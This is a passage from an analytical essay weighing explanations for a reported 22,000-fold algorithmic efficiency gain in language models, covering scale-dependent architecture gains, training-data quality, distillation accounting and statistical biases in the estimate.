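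If the scale-dependent explanation is right, progress should also look slow among models that are not Transformers. Ho and colleagues refitted their formula to only those models and got a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full set. Taken at face value, this counts against the explanation. But the 95% interval runs from -30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data are compatible with either rapid progress or none.

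The Transformer's own contribution is harder to reconcile. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 is far below the 352 that the reconstruction requires even for a Transformer trained on too little text. But their formula holds the Transformer's percentage advantage constant, so any widening of its lead would tend to be attributed to the passage of time. A version with separate exponents for Transformers and recurrent networks would be a fairer test, though it might not settle much with data this noisy.

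### Mixture of experts as another growing gain

The reconstruction treats mixture of experts as a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies for a larger, growing gain, but they differ in how fast the gain grows and how directly they test it.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. The expert layers had 64 times as many parameters as the ordinary layers they replaced. They also split each expert into as many as 16 smaller ones and sent every token to proportionally more of them. This lets the model match experts to tokens more precisely with about the same compute. They conclude from the fitted curves that a well-configured mixture trained with 10^20 FLOP performs as well as an ordinary Transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the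 multiple exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP.

On these figures, the gain grows only mildly with scale. It rises by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, doubling over five orders of magnitude, whereas the Transformer's lead over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase. The 40-fold figure is also a long extrapolation, since the largest runs probably used less than 10^20 FLOP. In Krajewski and colleagues' fit, the irreducible loss is 0.47, far below Hoffmann and colleagues' 1.69, and an error in this value would matter most at large scales.

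Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, find a lower gain but test it much more directly. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the gain follows a power law in total compute and the share of inactive experts, rising with both. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, the law predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP.

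A test of the prediction compared a 17.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses 0.85 billion parameters for each token, to an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture finished with a lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using less than a seventh of the compute. By the 6 × N × D rule, the two runs used about 5 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP, one below and one above the compute level in the reconstruction. No other scale-dependent gain in this debate has been tested so close to that level.

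Earlier comparisons may have found smaller gains because they trained mixture-of-experts and dense models on the same amount of text. Clark and colleagues, for example, trained models of every size on 130 billion tokens and concluded in 2022 that mixtures lose their advantage as they grow. Krajewski and colleagues attribute that finding to the fixed amount of text, which leaves larger models undertrained.

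For the same training compute, a mixture does best with a smaller active model and more text than an ordinary Transformer. Tian and colleagues fitted allocation rules for mixtures that use about 8% of their experts. Under those rules, the best mixture at 10^22 FLOP trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best ordinary Transformer, or 3.2 times as many per active parameter. An experiment that uses the best amount of text for the ordinary model will therefore miss some of the mixture's advantage. The trillion-token test largely avoids this problem, because a trillion tokens is several times the optimal amount for either model under the rules.

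Designs with many small experts came into use too late to contribute to the headline rate, which reflects only methods used by the models in the data. Gundlach and colleagues set these newer results aside because they fall outside the period. If they were included, replacing the reconstruction's factor of 2 for mixtures of experts with 7 would raise the total to about 11,800 and leave a factor of only 1.9 unexplained, while using 20 would overshoot the headline figure. Ho and colleagues mention mixtures of experts as an example of future algorithms that might scale differently from the models they studied. If few of those models were mixtures, even the factor of 2 does not belong in the reconstruction, and the unexplained factor doubles to 13.

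## The case that better data accounts for the difference

The scale-dependent gains leave a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, before counting any gain from better training text. If the Transformer's lead grows as the fitted curves imply, a 6.5-fold gain from better data would close the gap. If it doesn't, the known innovations other than data together give only about a 25-fold gain in small models, and better data would have to supply the remaining factor of 870.

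### Millidge's argument

In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI credits the best argument for the data explanation to AI researcher Beren Millidge, who made it in August 2025. Millidge thinks the label "algorithmic progress" is misleading because much of what it covers comes from better training data, and he would count data separately from compute and algorithms.

He sees few recent algorithmic changes that had a massive effect. The main ones he names are reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Both depend heavily on data. He considers the Muon optimizer and finer-grained experts minor by comparison. His most concrete example of the effect of data is Qwen3, an Alibaba model family that he says performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 with practically the same architecture and training setup.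 He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test.

Millidge also points to developers' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it comes from the big AI companies. The money pays doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions, answers and worked reasoning. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next. A model trained throughout on exam-like material will do better on exams than an equally able one trained on random web pages.

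Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. High spending on data shows that developers value it, but not how much training compute it saves, and much of this data is for post-training, which the 22,000-fold figure excludes. Part of Qwen3's advantage comes from compute, since it trained on more text. The periods also don't match well, because Millidge is mainly describing the three years before he wrote, while the headline figure covers 2014 to 2023.

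### How data lowers the compute that researchers count

Filtering saves compute. A token from a page of spam takes as much compute to train on as a token from a textbook. If a developer removes the spam, the model can reach the same performance with fewer tokens. The filter itself can take little compute to run. The best one that Li and colleagues tested is a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words.

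Synthetic data and distillation are harder to account for, because another model does some of the work. Synthetic data is text that a language model has written or rewritten. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model, usually a larger one, gives to every possible next token. With the usual approximations, the total compute for distilling one student is

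C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's predictions for the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. Epoch AI notes that researchers typically count only the first term, so they record a large efficiency gain when a developer has moved the compute to another model.

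DistilBERT, an early distilled version of BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3, an apparent 33-fold gain. Adding BERT's training brings the total to 103 units, and the gain disappears. If ten students share the same teacher, each one accounts for 13 units, 3 for its own training and 10 for its share of the teacher's, and the gain is nearly 8-fold.

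*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled study of the question, used students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When total compute included the teacher's training, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same compute. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only when a teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a compute level that rose with the student's size.

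A developer who already has a teacher model can reasonably leave out the teacher's compute. Leaving it out is misleading in a historical estimate of how little compute a capability requires, because nobody could have produced the student with the student's compute alone. Distillation also does little to extend the frontier. In Epoch AI's example, if the largest existing models used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reproduce those models' capabilities with less compute but doesn't give a developer with 10^25 FLOP a better model.

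Synthetic data can save a similar amount of training compute. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. Models trained on a lot of text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster when one-third of the text was rewritten and the rest was ordinary web text than when all of it was ordinary web text.

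Rewriting the text might take roughly as much compute as training on it. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If a third of those tokens are synthetic, the 7-billion-parameter model uses nearly 5 × 10^20 FLOP to write them, at two operations per parameter per token. Counting that would reduce a 5- to 10-fold gain to about 3- to 6-fold, even without the compute for reading the original pages or training the rewriting model. A developer who reuses the text for many models can spread this compute across them.

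Hidden compute probably explains only part of the fast measured progress. Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very high rates. This is one reason it doubts that better data fully accounts for the difference.

### Patel and Han's experiment

Millidge suggested testing this directly by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. He expected the data to matter much more than the recipes. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han published such an experiment. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect than their own estimate of 3.

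For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in architecture, optimiser, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. The datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. UltraFineWeb is much larger, and its makers filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

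Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Every run used GPT-2's tokeniser and passages of 2,048 tokens, so the results leave out any gains from better tokenisers or longer contexts. They tuned the learning rate on a few model sizes and used a fitted formula for the rest, except for OLMo-2, which came with its own settings.

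Because the training text varied, they compared models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple-choice. They then worked out how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the older one's score:

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
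| Both together | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | about 15 |
| Product of the separate gains | about 1.9 | about 44 |

The ranges cover one standard deviation, and the six-year gains for data and recipes are for the largest budget. Patel and Han describe the data gain (12.0x) as 3.24 times the recipe gain (3.7x). In doublings, data contributed 3.6 and recipes 1.9, so data accounted for roughly two-thirds of the combined gain.

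Two of the older entries did surprisingly badly. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including patents, computer code and medical papers, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, though they expect the Pile's greater size to give it an advantage in larger runs. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, even though it was better at predicting a fixed set of educational web pages. A different test could therefore change the ranking of both datasets and recipes.

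The experiment supports Millidge on the relative importance of data, but it doesn't reproduce the headline rate. A joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 58-fold over nine years, close to the 76-fold total from tests on small models. Data alone, at 1.51 times a year, would contribute about 41-fold in that time, far short of the 870-fold needed to close the gap without any contribution from scale.

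Better data looks much more promising as a supplement to the scale-dependent gains. A 1.51-fold gain each year compounds to 5.2-fold over the four years from 2019 to 2023, which would reduce the remaining factor of 6.5 to about 1.3. But this calculation multiplies a gain measured by benchmark scores by one measured by loss, and it assumes that the data gain is as large for models trained with 10^22 FLOP as for those trained with 10^19.

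### Why the joint gain is 15 instead of 44

Patel and Han conclude that improvements in data and models are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They then predicted each score by adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the dataset to the average. These predictions explained 88% of the variation in scores.

If the gains in compute were independent too, they would multiply to about 44-fold. The measured joint gain is about 15-fold, a third of that. If the separate gains were measured from a 2019 starting point, a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only about 1.25-fold from six years of better recipes, instead of 3.7-fold.

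These results can be partly reconciled, because effects that add in points don't necessarily multiply in compute. Suppose a better recipe always adds two points to the score. If doubling the compute adds one point with the old data, the recipe is worth two doublings. If doubling the compute adds two points with the new data, the same recipe is worth only one. The compute gains then don't multiply, even though the effects on the score add up exactly. They would multiply only if scores rose by the same amount per doubling for every combination of recipe and data, at every compute budget.

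A difference in slope probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because scores would then have to rise about six times as fast per doubling with the 2025 data as with the 2019 data. Some of the benefits probably overlap as well. Overlap could account for some of the 12% of variation that the additive formula misses, since that share includes interactions as well as noise. A good average fit over 49 combinations can also hide a poor fit for the newest recipe with the newest data.

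Noise may also contribute, because Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once, though they used at least three runs per point for the curves behind the compute gains. The joint range of 1.49- to 1.65-fold a year compounds to between 11- and 20-fold, while the low ends of the separate ranges multiply to 26-fold. Random error of the size they report is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. For the total from 2019 to 2025, 15-fold is the better figure because it comes from directly comparing the complete old and new combinations.

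### Differences between public datasets

Li and colleagues provide a check at much larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues, who based their factor of 3 for data on this study, say that Li and colleagues claim a 10-fold efficiency gain for their best dataset. The headline comparisons by Li and colleagues are slightly more modest. Besides the 6.6-fold saving relative to Llama 3 8B, they report that their model beat Llama 2 7B by 5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with one-seventh of the compute.

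Their tests with a fixed recipe isolate the effect of the data better. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens from different datasets, using about 6 × 10^21 FLOP each, and averaged the scores on 22 tasks. Zero corresponds to guessing and 100 to a perfect result:

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Top tenth of RefinedWeb-style text, chosen by the best classifier | 41.0 |

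In other runs at this model size, doubling the amount of text raised the score by 3.2 points with one dataset and 4.8 with another. The scores of the first four datasets differ by less than one doubling would add. The classifier's selection scores 6.8 points above C4, which is equivalent to using about 3 to 4 times as much compute. The finished dataset reached 44.1 with about the same amount of text, which would be equivalent to 4 to 9 times as much compute as C4, although other training settings may also have changed.

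A 10-fold gain is therefore near the top of what these results support, and it applies to a dataset from 2024, after the period that the headline rate covers. A factor of 3 or less seems reasonable for the differences among the large web datasets available by 2023.

Some of the gain came from ordinary engineering. When Li and colleagues trained a smaller model on text from a better extraction program, instead of the text already extracted by the web archive Common Crawl, its score rose from 20.7 to 24.1. They applied the same quality filters to both versions of the text.

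### Whether better data lowers the loss

The main objection to the data explanation is that these results use benchmark scores, whereas the 22,000-fold figure comes from loss on fixed collections of text, mostly Wikipedia. Better data might teach a model to answer questions without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Data could then explain much of the progress on benchmarks but little of this gap.

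There is a simple reason why the two measures can diverge. Suppose a model has learned its training text perfectly. Its loss on a test text is

L = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where P is the distribution of the test text and Q is the distribution of the training text. H(P) is the irreducible loss, and KL(P‖Q) measures how poorly Q predicts text drawn from P. Changing the training data can lower the loss of such a model only by making Q a better match for P. Spam filters and expert-written exam answers may do this, or they may not. Millidge's own argument suggests they sometimes won't, since he expects Llama 2 to beat Qwen3 at predicting spam and obscure forum posts from 2008.

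Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found this divergence in practice. For each of five small, high-quality reference sets, they trained a classifier to distinguish the set from ordinary web text, kept only the highest-scoring web pages, and trained 350-million-parameter models on them. They always kept enough pages that no model had to repeat its training text. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on a set of school science questions. But with four of the five reference sets, the loss on the reference set itself eventually rose as filtering became stricter. With two of them, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

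They attribute this to the classifier, which gives high scores to text that is much more common in the reference set than on the web, and so passes over good text that resembles ordinary web pages. They divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part, which was also the closest to the science questions, and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. A filter can therefore improve a benchmark score while raising the average loss on good text.

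Wikipedia is another example of how the best data for one measure may be the wrong choice for another. When Li and colleagues chose web pages that resembled Wikipedia, the model scored 35.7, compared with 41.0 when they chose pages that resembled instructions and plain-language explanations. Adding Wikipedia, books and other traditional sources to their finished dataset lowered a smaller model's score from 31.1 to 29.9. But Ho and colleagues mention that adding Wikipedia and similar text to the training data of a GPT-3-style model greatly reduced its perplexity on WikiText.

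*LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that the choice of pre-training data strongly affects the relationship between a model's losses on different texts and tasks, while architecture and optimiser settings have little effect. Better architecture mostly moves a model along the line relating these losses, while better data can move it to a different line, so a study that tracks only loss could miss part of what data contributes.

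In a forum discussion of Millidge's argument, a reader took the part of the 22,000-fold gain that the scaling experiments left unexplained, then about 3-fold, as evidence of gains from better data. Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the experiments, replied that the paper does not claim data must fill the remaining gap or try to explain improvements in capabilities. The gains it reports are in loss, and the relationship between loss and task performance is not well understood. He thinks many specific changes have led to many specific differences in capability, which are hard to measure in the same units.

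Better data can lower the loss on fixed text, so the objection goes too far if it denies this. Kang and colleagues measured their 5- to 10-fold gain from rewritten text by the loss on WikiText-103, one of the collections behind the headline rate, and on 14 kinds of text from the Pile. The prompts for one of the two rewriting styles asked for text like Wikipedia's, which may have helped. But similarity to the test text can't be the full explanation, because unfiltered web text matched the word frequencies of the test sets most closely and still did worse than the mixture. Models don't learn their training text perfectly, so text that is easier to learn from can lower the loss even if it is less similar to the test text.

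The type of synthetic data mattered a great deal. Rewritten text on its own was no better than web text, and generated textbooks on their own were much worse. Data can therefore raise or lower the loss on a fixed test, but the formula of Ho and colleagues can't separate data quality from other changes, so how much it contributed to the 22,000-fold gain is unknown. Data quality could plausibly account for a 6.5-fold gap. To account for an 870-fold gap measured by loss, its effect would have to be far larger than any these experiments found, even in benchmark scores.

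### Whether filtering still helps at large scale

Most of these tests used far less compute than the largest models, and the value of filtering may shrink as compute grows. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a larger one may be able to learn from it without harming the rest of what it learns. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget eventually has to train on the same text repeatedly. For these reasons, Patel and Han accept that their data gains might be smaller in larger models.

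Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this by applying five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text, to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as necessary, and measured the average loss on three fixed collections. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low but the best when there was enough of it. The smallest model showed no sign of the unfiltered text overtaking four of the five filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more did.

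Larger models could use text that looks worthless. Pages with their words in random order, for example, still contain information about which words appear together. When Mohri and colleagues added such pages to the original sample, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than with the original sample alone. The exception was a mix with eight times as much shuffled text as original text, but they had not trained the model on that mix long enough to see whether it would catch up.

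The compute needed to make filtering unnecessary rises steeply with the amount of text available. For a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text selected by a standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10^26, roughly 2,000 times less. The estimate also extrapolates very far, since the full collection is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample.

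If that estimate is roughly right, filtering was still useful at every scale that developers reached during the headline period. But its advantage has to shrink before it disappears, so a 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP may overstate the gain from the same data improvements at 10^22. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grows with scale. Multiplying a data gain measured in small models by an architecture gain extrapolated to large ones could therefore make the total too high.

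Other improvements in data may scale differently. Kang and colleagues found their largest gains when models of a fixed size trained on more text, but synthetic data became less favourable when they increased model size and kept the amount of text fixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and colleagues in which careful selection of training examples made the error fall faster than any power law. Such selection would produce gains that grow with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues add that the differences between most datasets are moderate in practice.

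## The case that the headline rate is inflated

Better data and gains that grow with scale are possible explanations for the 22,000-fold gain, but that estimate may itself be too high. With a halving time of about 17 months instead of 7.5, the gain would match the 76-fold total from the small-scale tests, and with one of just over nine months, it would match the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reached by extending their scaling curves. Both halving times are inside the interval that Ho and colleagues reported, which accounts for noisy data and the choice of formula but not for systematic bias in the method.

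### Differences between developers

The formula behind the headline rate assumes that all models released on the same date used equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that one company can have better algorithms than another in the same year. Random differences would distort the estimate little. But developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how far to scale up, so the quality of a developer's methods probably affects how much compute and text it uses.

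To show what this does to the estimate, Whitfill reduces the scaling law to its data term. He leaves out the irreducible loss and assumes that the number of parameters is not a limit. He then adds ε, which measures how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the trend for the date:

ln L = ln B - β·ln D - β_year·(Y - Y₀) - β·ε

As before, L is the loss, D is the amount of training text and Y is the date. The rate of progress, β_year/β, is the yearly growth in effective text. Researchers can look up L, D and Y for each model but not ε, so they have to fit the formula without its last term, which econometricians call an omitted variable problem.

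Suppose the developers with the most text also have the best methods, perhaps because teams that are good at data engineering are good at algorithms too. Their low losses come partly from ε, but the fit attributes the whole difference to D. It therefore overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress.

The bias reverses if developers with better methods use less text. Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic cares only about winning, and its algorithms are good enough to win with a modest dataset, it has no reason to use a huge one. The models trained on the most text would then tend to have the worse methods. Text would look less useful than it is, and the fit would attribute too much of the fall in loss to the passage of time.

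Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between D and ε, unless that correlation is too strongly negative. He finds it hard to say which sign is more likely.

He also ran a simulation to see how large the bias could be. It used the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, but he generated the losses himself, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. He then varied the correlation and fitted the formula to 1,000 simulated datasets for each value. These are continuous growth rates, so 45% means multiplying by e^0.45, or about 1.57, every year. The last column extends each rate over nine years:

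| Correlation between text and quality of methods | Estimated rate | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 16.5% | about 4 times |
| 0 | 45% (the true rate) | about 57 times |
| -0.5 | 93% | about 4,300 times |

The coefficients in the March 2024 version of the paper imply that effective text grew at about 90% a year, close to the bottom row. So a moderate negative correlation could make progress look about twice as fast as it was. If the headline rate were overstated to the same degree, the 22,000-fold gain would be about 125-fold. But Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed methods vary between developers.

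### A factor of nine

Whitfill roughly estimates the bias by comparing two estimates of β, which measures how much the amount of text matters. Experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping methods fixed, which rules out selection, give about 0.37. Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from published models. Their estimate is about nine times lower, as it would be if developers with better methods used much less text. Since β is the denominator in the rate of progress, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 reduces the rate to about a ninth.

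Dividing the rate by nine would stretch the halving time from 7.5 months to more than five and a half years. Nine years would then contain only 1.6 halvings, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to 3-fold. Dividing the total gain by nine would instead leave it at about 2,400-fold. Gundlach and colleagues mention Whitfill's correction only as a reduction of about an order of magnitude, which readers could easily take to mean a reduction in the total gain.

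A total gain of 3-fold is hard to believe, because the modern Transformer in the ablations was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. The gains from a few known innovations would then exceed the total instead of falling short of it.

Whitfill calls the calculation very much a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The result also depends on the 0.37, which comes from a later reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Their original fit gave 0.28, which would make the factor seven and the total gain about 4-fold.

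### Other reasons for the low exponent

Ho and colleagues had noticed the difference themselves. In their fit, loss falls roughly as C^(-1/20), close to Kaplan and colleagues' result but far from the exponents of around 0.3 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. When Ho and colleagues plotted the three scaling laws together, the curves had similar slopes between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP and diverged outside that range. Most of their models lie within or near that range, so their data can hardly distinguish a low exponent from a high one.

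Laws with such different exponents can have similar slopes because Hoffmann and colleagues subtract an irreducible loss and the headline fit does not. For example, the Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained have an exponent of 0.093 for reducible loss. At a total loss of 4.4, only 2.5 is reducible, so the total falls as if its exponent were 0.093 × 2.5/4.4, or about 0.053. This is close to the exponent of one-twentieth in the headline fit.

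Ho and colleagues put little weight on this explanation because they got very similar exponents when they added an irreducible loss to the formula. But the fitted irreducible loss was close to zero, so this check doesn't show how a realistic value such as 1.7 or 1.9 would affect the exponents.

If the exponent β is low mainly because the fit omits the irreducible loss, Whitfill's correction is mostly unnecessary. Omitting that loss shrinks the estimated effects of time and text by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The factor of nine comes from correcting β without also correcting β_year.

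Whitfill's own formulas also limit how much of the difference can be due to selection. The fit can only divide the average yearly fall in loss between growing datasets and better methods, so if ln D grows by g a year, the sum β_year + β·g stays the same however large the bias is. His simulation results imply a g of about 0.95, meaning that datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year. With the fitted coefficients, the sum is 0.036 + 0.040 × 0.95, or about 0.074.

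If β were 0.37, growing datasets alone would have contributed 0.35 to this sum, nearly five times the total. Methods would have had to get much worse every year to make up the difference. By this calculation, β can't be above about 0.078, the value at which methods would not have improved at all.

By the same calculation, even a much smaller bias would lower the estimate substantially. If the true β were 0.05 instead of 0.04, the rate of progress would fall from 0.90 to about 0.53 a year, and the nine-year gain in effective text would fall from about 3,300-fold to about 120-fold. These figures are approximate because they rely on Whitfill's one-term version of the scaling law, but a 25% error in such a small exponent seems entirely possible.

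### Ho's reply

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agrees that developers clearly don't all have equally good methods. He still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, because different approaches all suggest such rates are possible. However, these approaches all use data on existing models, and Whitfill says the selection problem affects almost every estimate of that kind.

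Ho also compares two OpenAI models, which reduces the effect of differences between developers. The small model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU after a similar amount of training compute, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Even this range is too wide to settle the question, since 2 times a year compounds to about 500-fold over nine years and 5 times a year to about 2 million-fold. The estimate also includes the effects of better data and any help from post-training.

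Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers themselves assign the compute or the algorithms. Patel and Han ran such an experiment, comparing old and new recipes and datasets. They found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which happens to equal the true rate in Whitfill's simulation. But they measured benchmark scores and stopped at 10^19 FLOP, so their result could miss gains that appear only in larger models.

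### Compute and time rose together

Even if all developers had equally good methods, the formula could count growth in compute as algorithmic progress. In Forethought's scenario, it counts the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as new inventions. Steven Byrnes says in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that if that lead were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, the method would record an extra 10-fold gain even if nobody had improved the algorithms in between. He puts this at 50% a year, although a 10-fold gain over seven years is closer to 39%. He concludes that the eight-month halving time is "mostly a weird artifact" of the method.

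But developers release models of many sizes every year, which should help separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. If a Transformer trained in 2025 did no better than one trained in 2018 with the same compute, a good statistical fit should show no progress. Byrnes's example produces false progress only if something prevents the fit from using the variation in size within each year.

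One possible cause is that the formula uses a single exponent for all architectures. Suppose the fitted exponent is 0.08, halfway between the values that Gundlach and colleagues found, 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the reducible loss of the newest Transformers falls by about 12% a year, while the formula predicts that compute will cut it by about 11%. The fit attributes the difference to time. Converted into compute, the difference looks like progress of about 26% a year, which is about a fifth of the headline rate when both are expressed as continuous rates.

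Ho and colleagues tried several formulas that allow the exponents to vary. The table gives the average squared error when each formula predicted a model that they had left out of the fit, using the best setting for each:

| Number in the paper | Yearly progress | Exponents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (preferred) | yes | the same for all models | 0.049 |
| 13 | yes | separate for Transformers | 0.050 |
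| 14 | only through the exponents | change with the year | 0.063 |
| 15 | yes | change with the year | 0.049 |
| 16 | none | the same for all models | 0.063 |
| 17 | none | separate for Transformers | 0.064 |

Formulas 13 and 15, which let the exponents vary, do about as well as the preferred formula, so the data don't favour fixed exponents over varying ones. But both also include steady yearly progress. Formula 14, which allows progress only through changes in the exponents, does no better than formulas with no progress.

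Formula 17, the closest to Byrnes's example, gives Transformers their own exponents and assumes that nothing else improved. It should predict well if the headline rate is mostly an artefact of the Transformer's steeper curve, but its error is about 30% higher than the preferred formula's. Its error is also slightly higher than that of formula 16, which treats all architectures alike.

This is evidence that something besides the Transformer's steeper curve improved over time. The improvement could have come from better data or changes in how researchers ran the tests, because the yearly term includes these as well as algorithms. Formula 17 also sets the two architectures equal at the smallest size in the data, which may not be true, and there are too few large LSTMs to be sure how their curve continues.

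Ho and colleagues' conclusion from formulas 14 and 15, that changes in the exponents contributed very little, is less secure. They let the exponents change with the logarithm of the year and find rates of change of about 0.001 to 0.01, which they consider very small. If "the year" is the calendar year, its logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the formulas could hardly have represented a change in the exponents. If it is a count that starts near 2012, the highest of these rates would change the exponents by about 0.02, which is large compared with a data exponent of 0.04.

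The result also depends on how scale enters the formula. When Ho and colleagues replaced parameters and text with total compute, the halving time fell to between 1 and 5 months. They rejected this version because its predictions were extremely poor for models left out of the fit, with an error of 0.72. It also treats a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as equal to a sensibly balanced model with the same total compute.

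A less extreme choice is whether to count text each time a model trains on it or only once, which matters because many early models made several passes over small datasets. Four ways of counting repeated text gave halving times of 3.5 to 9.2 months. The 3.5-month estimate came from leaving out about 90 models with an unknown number of passes.

Epoch AI now accepts that statistical approaches like this one tend to assume that gains from algorithmic innovations don't depend on scale. The tests above suggest that this assumption inflates the headline rate somewhat, but they give little evidence that it accounts for most of the rate.

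### The choice of reference algorithm

If some gains grow with scale, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

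The 63% is roughly what the fitted curves imply. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows by 48% a year if the LSTM's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and by 73% if the Transformer's compute grows at that rate. The 0% for progress measured against an ordinary Transformer assumes that a mixture of experts has the same advantage at every scale. If that advantage rises by about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, as Krajewski and colleagues' fit suggests, progress would be about 9% a year.

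As a continuous rate, 63% a year is slightly less than half the headline rate. So even if Ho and colleagues had measured everything against LSTMs, the Transformer's growing lead would not explain all the progress they found. Their formula, however, compares each model with a trend fitted to all of them, not with a single reference algorithm. They use a specific starting point only when they extend the rate back to 2014.

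Including the Transformer's growing lead inflates the headline rate if the rate is meant to measure how quickly researchers find better methods, because it counts the same invention repeatedly. The lead does belong in an estimate of how much compute a developer with 2014 methods would need today, since that developer would fall further behind every year.

### The choice of performance level

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train an image recognition model to one level of performance, AlexNet's, fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) show in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that this rate could vary by about a factor of ten with an easier or harder target.

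Better algorithms look more important when the target is harder, because old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. At a very easy target, a new method can even look worse than an old one. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which a miniature Transformer for images performed badly when limited to the compute of a 1989 digit-reading network.

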